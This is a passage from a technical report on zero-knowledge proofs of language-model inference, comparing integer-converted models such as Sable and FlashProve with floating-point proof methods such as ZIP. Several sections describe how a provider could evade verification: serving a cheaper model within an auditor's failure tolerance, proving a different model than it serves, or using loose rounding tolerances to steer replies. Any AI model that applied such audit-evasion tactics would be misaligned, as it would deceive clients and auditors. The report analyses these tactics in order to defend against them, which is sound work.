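| SiLU with 4 more bits | −1% | −5% | 9% |
| 16-bit output of the up projection | 3% | 8% | −10% |
| Unrounded input of the down projection | not tested | 57% | −16% |

The up and down projections are matrices in the feed-forward part of each layer. The figures for Qwen2.5-32B come from the whole test text, but those for the Qwen3 models come from only 24 windows. Qwen3-30B-A3B starts with such a small gap that minor changes in perplexity become large percentages. Its 145% (95% interval: 119% to 186%) means that the model with 12-bit queries and keys had a slightly lower perplexity than the bf16 original.

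Queries and keys contribute to the loss in all three models, but they aren't always the main cause. In Qwen3-32B, the 8-bit input of the down projection matters more. In Qwen2.5-32B, 63% of the gap remains unexplained. Solberg suspects the 8-bit inputs of the other matrix products and the 8-bit values in attention.

The softmax table, which approximates an exponential with integers, does not cause the integer model's departure from the original. The calibration text does not cause it either, since recalibrating Qwen2.5-32B on WikiText-2 training text instead of technical English left its perplexity practically unchanged.

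Solberg also looked for inputs on which the integer models give no result, and found none in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences of random or repetitive tokens. An attacker who knows the weights might still be able to construct such an input.

### The price of more precision

With 12-bit queries and keys, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-32B would be 5.1% above its bf16 value instead of 8.3%, and agreement would rise from 86.3% to 88.6%. But attention scores could then reach 2³⁰, which is too large for the table of exponentials, so the prover would have to round each score first.

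Solberg estimates that this would multiply the proving time by 1.30 for 4,096 tokens and by 1.68 for 16,384. The shorter proof, measured at 92.5 seconds, would then take about 120 seconds, and the longer one, measured at 397.5 seconds, would take about 668. At the same GPU rental rate, the longer proof would cost about 46 cents instead of 28. For Qwen3-32B, the estimated factors are 1.39 and 1.78.

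These factors come from the proving-time model, which predicted times well below the measured ones. At 16,384 tokens, attention accounted for most of the gap, so longer queries and keys may increase proving time by more than estimated.

A more precise softmax would increase proving time by an estimated 15% to 35% without improving accuracy, so there is no reason to use one.

Some improvements add no work for the prover. Dividing the available precision better between queries and keys lowered the excess perplexity of Qwen3-32B from 8.6% to 6.6%, and that of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 4.1% to 1.9%. It also raised their MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 percentage points.

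Another small change, using 9 bits for the input of the down projection in Qwen3-32B, removes 46% of the model's gap and fits within Sable's existing bounds. In an earlier version of the model, this improved perplexity and MMLU but lowered the GSM8K score. Solberg couldn't tell whether the drop was a real loss of accuracy or another change of style, and didn't adopt the 9-bit input.

### Activations and weights

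Yoon and colleagues studied nine models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they kept the activations at 16 bits and reduced the weights to 8, perplexity was at most about 1.2 times that of the bf16 model. When they instead kept the weights at 16 bits and reduced the activations to 8, the perplexity of most models was more than ten times as high as the original. Most models needed activations of at least 12 or 14 bits to come close to the original perplexity.

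Sable rounds its activations to 8 bits before matrix products but loses only a few percent. Its rotation and its separate scales for each token probably explain much of the difference from the results of Yoon and colleagues, whose main tests use static scales.

The scaling rule can matter more than the number of bits. Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 9.12 in bf16 on C4, a collection of web pages. Yoon and colleagues measured 17.30 when the model used 12-bit weights and activations with fixed scales, and 9.13 when each token had its own scale.

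### The normalization table

In the same study, evenly spaced 16-bit tables for the non-linear functions made several models useless. The table below gives each model's perplexity on WikiText-2, divided by the perplexity of the same 16-bit model with exact functions.

| Model | All tables 16-bit | 16-bit RMSNorm table, other functions exact | RMSNorm table 24-bit, others 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
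| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,127 | 1,127 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,497 | 1,528 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5 | 32.6 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 131 | 1.04 | 1.001 |

In the first three models, the inverse square root in RMSNorm causes nearly all of the departure from the original. A finer table for this one function corrects it, so the prover doesn't need large tables for every function.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is different because it also normalizes its queries and keys. The damage appears only when both kinds of normalization use coarse tables. When Yoon and colleagues made either kind exact and left all the other tables at 16 bits, the ratio fell to 1.04 or less.

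Larger models aren't always more sensitive. The same 16-bit tables tripled the perplexity of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, but had no effect on Qwen2.5-3B. Sable's unevenly spaced table seems to avoid the problem. In Qwen3-32B, replacing Sable's normalization of queries and keys with a floating-point version made no measurable difference.

### What 16-bit integers can preserve

Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that comes next in the text, so it can miss changes in the probabilities of other tokens. Yoon and colleagues therefore also compared the full next-token distributions of the original and integer versions of the five largest Qwen and Llama models in their study. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(P/Q) over all possible next tokens, weighted by P, where P is a token's probability in the original model and Q its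 probability in the integer model. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical.

With 16-bit weights and activations and the finer RMSNorm tables where needed, the divergence on WikiText-2 was between 0.004 and 0.015. On average, the two models shared 94% to 96% of their five most likely tokens. At 12 bits, the divergence rose to between 0.04 and 0.55, and the overlap fell to between 65% and 88%. Llama-3.1-8B had the worst results and also lost more than the other models on benchmark questions.

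Integer arithmetic can therefore stay close to the original if the numbers have enough bits. Sable's lower accuracy is partly due to its field, which is fast but too small for sums of 16-bit products.

However, the 16-bit results come from a simulation, not from complete proofs. The simulation rounds each number to the precision of the integer model but computes in floating point, and it leaves some steps, including the attention scores, entirely in floating point. In a check on GPT-2 Small, computing in bf16 introduced a relative error of about 0.0017, more than twice the 0.0007 caused by rounding to 16 bits. Some of the remaining difference from the original model may therefore come from the simulation.

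### Comparing the systems

According to Solberg, FlashProve's most likely token matches that of the 16-bit model at 93.2% of positions on one set of WikiText-2 text and at 90.6% on another. The agreement for Sable's three models is 82.4% to 88.7%.

The figures don't establish that FlashProve's arithmetic is more accurate, because they come from different models, and agreement depends on how often a model's top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Even within Sable, Qwen3-32B has a smaller increase in perplexity than Qwen2.5-32B but lower agreement. The amount of preceding text at each position can also matter, because more context often makes the next token easier to predict. FlashProve also starts from 4-bit weights, so some of its disagreement may come from those weights and not from the conversion to a provable model.

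Yoon and colleagues report a different measure, the overlap between two models' top five tokens. Two models can share all five and still rank a different one first. The ratios that Yoon and colleagues report for lookup tables also exclude any loss from 16-bit weights and activations, because the baseline already uses them.

A fair ranking would need to use the same original model, text and measure for each system. It would also need task benchmarks, which Solberg ran for Sable but FlashProve's developers did not report.

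### Long replies

Measuring agreement on a fixed text understates how much a whole reply can change. Once the integer model picks a different token from the original, the two models continue from different texts, so every later prediction can change too.

A simple estimate treats each position as an independent event. With 86.3% agreement, the chance that ten tokens in a row match is

0.863¹⁰ ≈ 0.23.

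On average, about six tokens would match before the first difference, and the first 100 tokens would all match in fewer than one in a million replies. With the 95.5% agreement of FP8, the first ten tokens would all match 63% of the time, and the first 100 about 1% of the time.

Agreement at one position isn't independent of agreement at others. The next token is usually nearly certain at the end of a long word or in a phrase the model is copying from the prompt, but several tokens may be about equally likely at the start of a sentence. Disagreements therefore cluster. If the models always agreed in half of all passages and agreed at 72.6% of positions in the other half, the average would still be 86.3%, but ten tokens in a row would match about 52% of the time.

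The estimate also depends on the test text. Wikipedia articles contain names, dates and wording that the model would not have generated. In greedy decoding, the model always outputs its most likely token, so its own text is probably easier for it to predict, and the two versions may generate the same tokens for longer than the estimate suggests.

Random sampling can also make the original and the integer model choose different tokens, even if they use the same random number. The sampler assigns each token a part of the interval from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability, then selects the token whose part contains the random number. If the first token has a probability of 0.50 in the original and 0.48 in the integer model, a draw of 0.49 selects that token in the original but the next one in the integer model. Song names long sequences and near-ties in sampling as the cases where a native floating-point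 server diverges from the integer model.

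## What a proof about the integer model shows

A valid proof shows that the committed integer model gives this reply to this prompt. Solberg points out that the proved statement does not involve the original bf16 model. Connecting the reply to the model the provider advertises therefore requires other evidence, which not everyone can obtain.

### From the original model to the reply

In Sable, four steps lead from training to a proved reply.

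1. The developer trains the model and saves its bf16 weights in a file, the checkpoint.
2. A conversion program turns the checkpoint into the integer model.
3. A registry publishes the weight commitment and a digest of all other constants, such as scales and tables.
4. The server runs the integer model on the prompt and proves the reply.

The proof covers only the last step. Who can check the others depends on whether the weights are public.

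| Claim | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint is the advertised model | Anyone who downloads it | The company, or an evaluator with access |
| The integer model comes from the checkpoint | Anyone who reruns the conversion | The company, or an evaluator with access |
| The commitment belongs to the integer model | Anyone who recomputes it | The company, or an evaluator with access |
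| The reply comes from the committed model | Anyone with the proof | Anyone with the proof |

Converting Qwen2.5-32B takes less than four minutes on one GPU, and Solberg got identical models from two runs. But the conversion program uses floating-point arithmetic, so another GPU may occasionally round a tie the other way. Changing a single weight gives a completely different commitment, so someone who gets a different commitment would have to compare the two sets of weights to find out whether they differ only in such ties.

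FlashProve's chain has an extra step, because its integer model comes from a 4-bit version of Maverick that a third party released. A client who cares about Meta's original model also has to check the 4-bit quantization.

Rerunning a conversion shows where the integer model came from, but not whether it behaves like the original. Checking that requires measuring perplexity, token agreement and benchmark scores, and Solberg considers reporting these measurements part of any deployment.

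With closed weights, a client has to trust the published commitment or ask for further proofs. Even Sable's soundness depends on such trust or proof, because its theorem assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Solberg suggests one range proof per release. A company could also prove that it converted a committed checkpoint correctly, but clients would still not know whether that checkpoint was the advertised model.

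One could also prove how the committed model performs on a benchmark. An MMLU answer is a single letter, which suits FlashProve's default proof of one token. At 24 requests every 223 seconds, all 14,042 questions would take one H100 about 36 hours, if the prompts fit in 1,024 tokens. The prompts in Solberg's tests averaged about 700. This would connect the commitment to a score, although a weaker model trained on the test questions might reach the same score.

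The Hollow-LLM paper, published at the security conference IEEE S&P in 2026, shows that a provider can produce a valid proof over hidden weights without doing the expected amount of computation.

### Serving one model and proving another

Anthropic says such proofs are meant to show that the committed model produced each response. If a provider serves a floating-point model and uses the integer version only for proofs, the committed integer model didn't produce the response. A response that the provider generated honestly then has a valid proof only if the integer model chooses the same tokens.

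If tokens agreed as often as reported for FlashProve on Wikipedia text, between one in fifteen and one in eleven honest replies would fail even the default check, which covers a single token. Strict proofs of every token in a long reply would fail much more often.

A client who gets no proof can't tell whether rounding changed a token or the provider used a cheaper model. An auditor would have to tolerate some failures, and a provider could take advantage of that. Suppose the auditor accepts a failure rate of 10%, honest replies fail 7% of the time, and replies from a cheaper model fail 20% of the time. The provider could use the cheaper model for almost a quarter of requests. The provider would save money only if clients rarely asked for proofs, because each proof takes far more computation than the substitution saves.

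When a proof covers the whole reply, it hardly matters which model generated the text. The text is exactly what the integer model would have given, so a client who would have accepted the integer model's answer is no worse off.

### Serving the integer model

The mismatch disappears if the provider serves the integer model itself. The proof then covers the function that ran, but customers get slightly less accurate answers. Solberg compared the speed of Sable's serving engine with SGLang on the same GPU, using Qwen2.5-32B with prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512.

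| Version | Tokens/s, 1 request | Tokens/s, 32 requests | Wait for first tokens, 32 requests | Tokens/s including the wait, 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, Sable's engine | 27.5 | 428.5 | 38.8 s | 212.9 |
| FP8, SGLang | 25.3 | 542.0 | 14.6 s | 365.7 |
| bf16, SGLang | 21.0 | 269.7 | 23.2 s | 195.5 |

With a single request, speed depends mostly on how fast the GPU can read the weights, so the two 8-bit versions are about equally fast. With 32 requests, the integer model generates tokens at 79% of the FP8 rate. It is much slower at processing prompts, and its overall throughput is 58% of FP8's. The bf16 version is slow in this test partly because its weights leave too little memory for 32 requests, so SGLang ran about 19 at a time.

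Some of the gap to FP8 comes from Sable's implementation. Its engine processes prompts two at a time, and its matrix products run on an older GPU program than SGLang's. The engine is further behind on mixture-of-experts models. For 32 requests, it generates 131 tokens per second with Qwen3-30B-A3B and 412 with the dense Qwen3-32B, even though Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth as many weights per token.

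The integer model doesn't need special hardware. To compute an attention score, for example, the engine adds 128 products of two integers, each at most 180 in absolute value. The sum is at most 4,147,200 in absolute value, and 32-bit floating-point numbers can exactly represent every integer up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. The GPU's ordinary floating-point units can therefore add these products in any order without rounding.

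### Is the integer model the right one to prove?

Song objects to proofs about a model "invented for the proof" and wants the commitment to cover the weights and number formats that production servers use.

There is still a good case for the integer model. Providers already sell FP8 versions of their models, which also change some tokens, and few customers regard the bf16 version as the only real one. A provider could sell the integer model under its own name, with its own benchmark scores. It would be better defined than the usual product, since the same prompt and seed would give the same reply on any GPU and at any load. An evaluation would apply to exactly the function that customers use. Ordinary floating-point serving can't offer this, as the 80 different replies about Feynman show. Some kernels make it reproducible, but they also slow it down.

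The argument against it is that a model's reputation, published scores and any safety evaluations usually come from the floating-point version. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, a proof of which model is running would help an auditor or user find out whether it is the model third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. Converting a model to integers is such a modification. Solberg's tests measure knowledge, arithmetic and text prediction, but not whether the integer model refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the original. Qwen3-32B's switch to a longer answering style suggests that a conversion can change behaviour without much effect on the usual scores.

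Evaluators could answer most of this objection by testing the integer model once per release. The provider would still have to persuade customers to accept a slower and somewhat less accurate model, or else run two versions. Song's criticism is therefore strongest against a provider that serves floating-point replies but proves integer ones, and much weaker against one that serves, evaluates and proves the same integer model.

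### Inputs without a proof

Even a provider that serves the integer model may sometimes be unable to produce a proof, because Sable's function is partial. It has no value for some inputs, such as those that produce a number too large for the SiLU table, so there is no correct output to send or prove. Similar limits apply to the shifts after attention and after the feed-forward part, and the Qwen3 models have a few more.

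With the special limits that Solberg added for very small vectors, every token in the vocabulary works in the first position. Without them, a prompt would have no result if it began with any of seven rare tokens in Qwen3-32B, or either of two in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Solberg scanned for such inputs in 3.45 million tokens of real text, made up of the WikiText-2 test set, all the GSM8K prompts and 2,000 MMLU prompts. The scan also covered 160 sequences of 4,096 tokens that were meant to be difficult. Each contained a single repeated token, random tokens, random digits, random bytes, or repeated phrases of the sort people use to override a model's instructions. None of these inputs took any of the three models outside the permitted ranges.

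The real text is repetitive, so counting sequences is safer than counting tokens. All 1,319 GSM8K prompts begin with the same eight worked examples, which make up most of their 1.75 million tokens and produce the same intermediate values each time. No failures in 3,464 sequences means, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.09% of similar prompts would fail, and the repetition makes even this figure optimistic.

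The scan also covered only prompts, but a proof includes the generated reply, so a value could still go out of range partway through the reply. None of the scanned sequences was longer than 4,096 tokens, whereas Sable can prove sequences of up to 16,384. None of the difficult inputs was designed using the weights, as an attacker's might be.

A client who is refused an answer can run the integer function to check whether it really has no value for that prompt, but only if the model's weights are public. Otherwise, the client cannot tell a genuine failure from a provider's excuse. If the function were defined to clip every value to its permitted range, it would always give a result. Sable already does this in some places, but clipping adds to the prover's work, and the answer may be useless when values are heavily clipped.

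### Can a missing proof leak information?

Song argues that failures to produce a proof can break zero knowledge. A simulator without the weights can imitate the proofs, but a client also sees whether a proof arrives. If that depends on the model's hidden activations, the simulator cannot determine when to withhold one.

In Song's example, 2⁻²⁰ of responses fail, or about one in a million. A client who sends 2²⁰ requests sees at least one failure with probability

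1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63,

whereas a simulator that always delivers a proof would never show one. The simulator could instead fail at random at the same rate. The client could then resend a prompt that had failed. If the server's arithmetic is reproducible, the same prompt fails again, but a random failure almost certainly doesn't recur.

The leak would be much faster for a provider that serves a 16-bit model and proves an integer one. At the disagreement rates measured for FlashProve, a client would have a 51% to 63% chance of seeing a failure within ten requests. FlashProve's proofs could still be perfectly zero-knowledge, because the information would come from the requests that have no proof.

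An attacker can tell a real service from a simulated one without learning enough to steal the weights. If one request in a million fails, the pattern of failures across a million requests chosen without regard to the model reveals at most about 21 bits, while the integer weights of Qwen2.5-32B take up 260 billion bits. An attacker who can find prompts close to a limit learns more, up to one bit per request. The text of the replies also depends on the hidden activations and probably reveals far more about them than the failures do. Song's argument therefore rules out strict zero knowledge but doesn't show that the leak is useful to an attacker.

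If a provider announces an outage whenever a proof fails, the announcement still leaks information because, as Song notes, it depends on the same hidden values. Withdrawing the faulty configuration for everyone at least limits the leak to earlier requests.

If the provider serves the integer model, only inputs without a defined result cause this kind of failure, and clipping every value would eliminate such inputs. Song's design, FlashProve-Next, keeps the floating-point model and accepts results within a certified error bound for each operation. As long as the GPU programs stay within these bounds, every honest reply has a proof, even when the prompt is adversarial.

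That is a demanding assumption, and Song found a common configuration that violates it. By default, PyTorch, the software that ran the models, lets the GPU split some long sums and keep the partial results in bf16. With Qwen3-0.6B, 2,268 of 3,024 rows in two kinds of matrix product fell outside their bounds, by a factor of up to 31. With Llama-3.2-1B, the factor reached 39. The bounds hold only if the provider turns this setting off. Song also had to slightly widen the bound for another operation, SiLU, because the computed result was exactly zero for some large negative inputs.

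With the correct setting and the wider bound, none of the 392,928 blocks of computation tested in the two models failed. Nor did any of the 1.85 million blocks and 1.96 million rows tested in five other models. These tests are far too small to confirm Song's target of at most one failure in 2²⁰ responses. Even if the 3.8 million newer results were independent, they would be compatible with one failure in 1.3 million checks, or roughly one in 4,000 responses, since a proof has 315 checks by default. The claim that failures never happen rests on an error analysis of each operation, and testing can only uncover mistakes in that analysis. Such a mistake makes honest proofs fail but doesn't help a dishonest provider pass.

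### Exact and loosely specified arithmetic

Missing proofs are a problem for honest providers. If the same prompt has several valid results, a dishonest provider can benefit. Sable prevents this because the weights, the prompt and the seed determine every intermediate value, so only one reply can pass verification.

It is easy to leave more room than intended. Suppose a system proves a rounded division by 256 by accepting any remainder from −128 to 128. For an input of 384, both

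384 = 256 × 1 + 128 and 384 = 256 × 2 − 128

are valid, so the prover can choose between 1 and 2. Sable's range excludes one of the two endpoints, which leaves 2 as the only answer.

One such choice rarely changes the text, but a model with billions of intermediate values can involve a great many. Twenty independent two-way choices give about a million valid executions. If a customer asks which of two products to buy and the model is almost evenly split between them, the provider might find an execution that favours its business partner. The proof would be valid, but it would show only that the reply is one of those the rules permit. The tolerance in zkLLM's softmax check leaves the provider some of this freedom.

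A tolerance can be harmless if its total effect is known. Suppose all the permitted choices together can change the gap between the two highest token scores by at most 0.1. If the gap is 2, they can't change which token scores highest. The provider can manipulate only near-ties, and a client who knows the bound can treat those tokens with caution. Without such a bound, the client can't tell which parts of a reply the provider was free to choose.

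A gap in one of the checks can allow a forgery even when the function is defined exactly. In a test on a small model that normalizes its queries and keys, Solberg used wrap-around to forge some of the scales, which changed every generated token. Sable rejects the forgery, but only because Solberg had divided one inequality by four to keep its values below p.

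## Proving floating-point operations one by one

A provider could try to prove the exact floating-point additions and multiplications that its GPUs performed. The proof would then cover the original model, and an honestly computed reply would never fail verification because of a conversion to integers. But producing the proof would take a lot of work, because a prover needs dozens to thousands of constraints for each floating-point addition, and a large model performs billions of these additions per token.

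### One addition

A bf16 significand has eight significant bits, so one can write it as an integer from 128 to 255 and adjust the exponent to match. In the sum 256 + 1.5, for example, 256 is 128 × 2¹ and 1.5 is 192 × 2⁻⁷.

| Step | 256 + 1.5 | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpack both numbers | 128 × 2¹ and 192 × 2⁻⁷ | Range checks on signs, exponents and significands |
| Compare the exponents | 1 is 8 more than −7 | A comparison |
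| Shift | 128 × 2⁸ = 32,768 | A lookup of 2⁸ and a multiplication |
| Add | 32,768 + 192 = 32,960, in units of 2⁻⁷ | One field addition |
| Normalize | 32,960 / 2⁸ = 128.75, in units of 2 | A lookup of 2⁸ and a range check |
| Round | 129 | A range check and a test for ties |
| Pack the result | 129 × 2¹ = 258 | A range check on the exponent |

The exact sum is 257.5. Its neighbours in bf16 are 256 and 258, and 258 is closer.

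In a finite field, the calculation would consist of only the "Add" row. For many proof systems, the size of a circuit is its number of R1CS constraints, each of which requires the product of two sums to equal a third sum. A field addition can be part of one of these sums, so it doesn't need its own constraint.

To compare the exponents, the prover puts the number with the larger exponent first and uses a range check to prove that the first exponent minus the second lies between 0 and 255. In the wrong order, the difference would be −8, which fails the check.

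The prover looks up the power of two for the shift in a small table. Exponents in bf16 can differ by more than 250, and 2²⁵⁰ is far too large for a field of 31 or 64 bits. But when the exponents differ by ten or more, the smaller number can't change the rounded result, so the table can stop there. The proof then needs another comparison to select either the sum or just the larger number.

In normalization, the prover supplies the power of two, and a range check shows that it is the right one. For 32,960, the right divisor is 2⁸, because 2⁷ would give 257.5 and 2⁹ about 64.4, both outside the range from 128 to 256. After a subtraction, the prover may have to multiply instead of divide. For example, 256 − 255 leaves 1, which the prover has to multiply by 128.

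Rounding resembles the rescaling step in fixed-point arithmetic:

32,960 + 128 = 256 × 129 + 64.

The divisor there is a public constant, however, while here it depends on the data, and so does the permitted range of the remainder. A remainder of 0 means a tie, and the significand must then be even. For 256 + 1, the quotient is 129 with remainder 0, so the significand becomes 128 and the result is 128 × 2¹, or 256. Rounding can also turn a significand of 255.6 into 256, which has nine bits, so the prover then has to halve it and raise the exponent by one.

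Special values need further rules. The lowest value of the exponent field marks zero and the subnormals, which are numbers below 2⁻¹²⁶ in magnitude whose leading digit is 0 instead of 1. The highest value marks infinity, produced by overflow, and NaN ("not a number"), produced by operations such as infinity minus infinity.

Testing for zero takes two equations. The prover supplies a bit b and a number v, and the proof checks that

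b · x = 0 and x · v = 1 − b.

If x is not zero, the first equation forces b to be 0, and v is the inverse of x. If x is zero, the second equation forces b to be 1. The relation must be the same for every prompt, so the circuit includes checks for every special case, even if none occurs. A designer could exclude infinities and NaN from the relation, but then a computation that produced one could not be proved.

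A single large table would replace all these steps, but it would need a row for every pair of inputs. That is 2³² rows (about 4.3 billion) for bf16, and 2⁶⁴ for the 32-bit numbers that GPUs usually use for running sums.

### One multiplication

Multiplication is simpler because the numbers need no alignment. To compute 258 × 1.5, the prover multiplies the significands, 129 × 192 = 24,768, and adds the exponents, which gives units of 2⁻⁶. The product of two integers from 128 to 255 lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶, so normalization shifts it right by either 7 or 8 places. Here 24,768 is below 2¹⁵, so the shift is 7 and the quotient is 193.5. This tie rounds to the even neighbour, 194, so the result is 194 × 2 = 388 instead of the exact 387.

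The proof still needs the range checks for normalization and rounding, the tie rule, the special cases and a check that the new exponent is in range. It does not need the exponent comparison or the alignment shift.

### Why long sums are the worst case

Matrix products consist of dot products, and a dot product in Qwen2.5-32B can have 27,648 terms. The multiplications needn't cause rounding, because the product of two 8-bit significands has at most 16 bits and fits into the 24 significant bits of a 32-bit floating-point number. But the GPU repeatedly rounds the running sum as it adds the terms. The result therefore depends on the order of the terms, so the proof has to follow the order that the GPU program used.

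Sumcheck proves integer matrix products efficiently because the output C is exactly AB. In floating point, C differs from AB by accumulated rounding errors, so the equation C = AB is false even for an honest prover. Sumcheck could handle an equation that sets each output equal to the exact sum plus all the rounding errors. But each error depends on the partial sum at that point, so the prover would have to commit to the partial sums and check each rounding separately.

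Processing one token with Qwen2.5-32B takes about 32 billion rounded additions. At four bytes each, the partial sums alone would take 128 GB. If each addition needed ten lookups, one token would need 320 billion lookups, three times as many as Sable's entire proof for 4,096 tokens uses.

### The measured penalty

Yoon and colleagues compared integer and floating-point proofs on one layer of Qwen2.5-14B. They proved the layer's seven matrix products for a single token, using DeepProve for 16-bit integers and circuits by Ernstberger and colleagues for floating point. The floating-point proof was too slow to run in full, so they timed eight output columns of each matrix and scaled the times up in proportion to the number of columns.

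| Computation | Floating-point | Integer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 columns, sums of 5,120 terms | 19.0 s | 1.1 s | 17 |
| 8 columns, sums of 13,824 terms | 42.4 s | 1.4 s | 31 |
| All seven matrices, full width | 121,944 s (estimated) | 95.5 s | 1,277 |

The estimate is almost 34 hours for the full layer and about 67 days for all 48 layers. Memory is an equally serious obstacle. With sums of 13,824 terms, eight columns took 40.8 GiB in floating point and 0.3 GiB with integers.

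The measured ratios are only 17 and 31, and the figure of more than 1,200 comes from extrapolation. Part of the increase is real, because going from 8 to 5,120 columns made the integer proof only 11 times slower, while a floating-point proof has to check 640 times as many partial sums. But the two floating-point timings suggest that about five seconds of the proof time is fixed, and the extrapolation multiplies that too. A straight line through the two measurements gives a ratio of about 970 for the full layer.

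The comparison also involves two different proof systems, so the number format accounts for only part of the gap. However, using a single token favours floating point. An integer prover has to go through all the weights even for one token, and further tokens add little work. The floating-point prover has to check a new set of partial sums for every token, so the ratio would probably be larger for a long prompt.

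Yoon and colleagues also compared floating-point and fixed-point arithmetic within the same proof system. They wrote a program that uses a model's probabilities for the tokens of a text to decide whether the text was probably in the model's training data. They proved its execution in SP1, which proves ordinary programs instruction by instruction. For 4,096 tokens, the version with 32-bit floating-point numbers took 6.5 million processor cycles and 91 seconds to prove. The fixed-point version took 0.33 million cycles and 33 seconds, of which about 25 seconds were SP1's fixed overhead. The program mainly computes logarithms, which the fixed-point version looks up in a table, so the test doesn't measure how much slower proofs of matrix products become without sumcheck.

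### Boolean circuits and relative errors

The direct way to prove a floating-point operation is to copy the chip's logic as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that work on single bits. Mystique (Weng et al., 2021) does this for the floating-point parts of a computation, following IEEE 754, the standard that defines floating-point formats and their rounding. The circuits reproduce floating-point results exactly, but one 32-bit multiplication takes 8,854 gates. Mystique supports only 32-bit numbers, and its proofs aren't succinct, meaning they aren't much shorter than the computation itself.

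Garg, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Succinct Zero Knowledge for Floating Point Computations*, gave up exact rounding. The prover still runs the program in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. For an operation g with inputs a and b and output c, however, the proof only has to show that

|c − g(a, b)| ≤ δ · |g(a, b)|,

where g(a, b) is the exact result and δ is the largest relative error that correct rounding can cause. This replaces normalization, rounding and the tie rule with a single inequality.

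The remaining step is to prove that a number z is positive, which normally requires splitting it into bits. Garg and colleagues instead use a theorem of Legendre, which implies that if z is a positive integer, 4z − 3 is the sum of three squares. For z = 6, 21 = 4² + 2² + 1². If z is zero or negative, 4z − 3 is negative and can't be a sum of squares. The prover supplies the three numbers and proves that the equation holds. The three numbers have to be small, because otherwise their squares could wrap around in the finite field and add up to a negative number.

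The table compares the constraints per operation. The middle column uses the same inequality but proves it by splitting numbers into bits.

| Operation | Exact Boolean circuit | Relative error, with bits | Relative error, Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit addition | 2,456 | 296 | 89 |
| 32-bit multiplication | 8,854 | 207 | 35 |
| 64-bit addition | 15,637 | 528 | 115 |
| 64-bit multiplication | 44,899 | 439 | 24 |

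In a Boolean circuit, multiplication is much harder than addition because the circuit must build the product from individual bits. In a finite field, multiplying two significands takes one step, so with the inequality, multiplication is easier than addition.

Garg and colleagues estimate that their prover would be 57 times as fast as an exact one for 32-bit numbers and 236 times as fast for 64-bit numbers. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in constraints because their method needs larger elliptic curves. They estimate that it would be only 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast as the bit-splitting method, with proofs twice as long. Most of the speedup therefore comes from the weaker statement rather than the new way of proving it.

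The inequality sometimes permits a result that correct rounding would exclude. In bf16, δ is 1/256, so for 508 + 0.25, whose exact sum is 508.25, the permitted error is about 1.99. Correct rounding gives 508, but 510 also satisfies the inequality because it is only 1.75 away from the exact sum. For 256 + 1.5, 258 is the only bf16 number that satisfies the inequality.

According to Garg and colleagues, this freedom matters little in a zero-knowledge proof, because a dishonest prover can choose hidden inputs that produce the largest possible rounding error anyway. The argument is weaker for a language model, because the provider has committed to the weights and the client knows the prompt. With exact rounding the provider would have nothing left to choose, but the inequality lets it choose how to round at many of the billions of additions.

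For some algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination, mathematicians have proved how much errors of this size can change the final result. For programs without such an analysis, Garg and colleagues assume that the output is robust because it already tolerates ordinary rounding. This is plausible for unintentional errors, which partly cancel out, but a provider that wants to change a particular token would choose errors that all push the result in the same direction.

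### Exact circuits for locations

Ernstberger and colleagues returned to the exact rules of IEEE 754 in *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs* (2025). A SNARK is a short proof that needs no interaction with the verifier. They wanted to let someone prove a statement about a location without revealing its coordinates. Their program checks that a latitude and longitude match a cell in a grid covering the Earth. The check uses trigonometry, so it needs real numbers.

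For one location, the circuit has about 25,500 constraints. DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, who later used the system as a baseline, measured 0.66 seconds to produce a proof and 8.6 milliseconds to check it. The proof is under 400 bytes. For 512 locations, the circuit has about 10 million constraints and proving takes 220 seconds.

These times are practical for a phone that occasionally proves its location. A neural network needs far more operations. Multiplying a vector by a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix takes 26 million multiplications and about as many additions. But the circuits cover the basic operations of a neural network, and Yoon and colleagues reused them, as did the developers of ZIP.

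### ZIP

ZIP is the most complete attempt to prove a floating-point neural network. Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision*, use 64-bit numbers, which have 53 significant bits. They reuse the circuits of Ernstberger and colleagues for the linear layers and focus their own work on the non-linear functions, which are especially hard to prove in floating point. They estimate that a GeLU built from exact 64-bit operations would need 6.8 million constraints.

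ZIP checks the result of a GeLU without repeating its computation.

1. The provider runs the network in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Suppose that a GeLU receives x and returns y.
2. A public table divides the range from −5 to 5 into intervals. The prover shows that two hidden numbers are neighbouring endpoints in this table and that x lies between them.
3. Another public table holds a polynomial for each interval that approximates GeLU there. The prover shows that its hidden coefficients form one complete polynomial from the table.
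4. The prover evaluates the polynomial at x, using circuits for floating-point addition and multiplication. Call the result f.
5. The prover shows that |y − f| ≤ δ|f|. The next layer then receives y, the accurate value, instead of the approximation f.

Step 5 needs no absolute values. With u = y − f and w = δf, the inequality holds exactly when (w + u)(w − u) is not negative, and the sign bit of a floating-point number indicates whether it is negative.

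The tables are small, with 70 coefficients and 8 endpoints for GeLU. An ordinary lookup argument proves only that each coefficient appears somewhere in the table, so a dishonest prover could combine coefficients from different polynomials. To prevent this, Riasi and colleagues add a list for each coefficient that is all zeros except for a single 1 marking the coefficient's position in the table. They require these positions to be consecutive and within one polynomial, and do the same for the endpoints.

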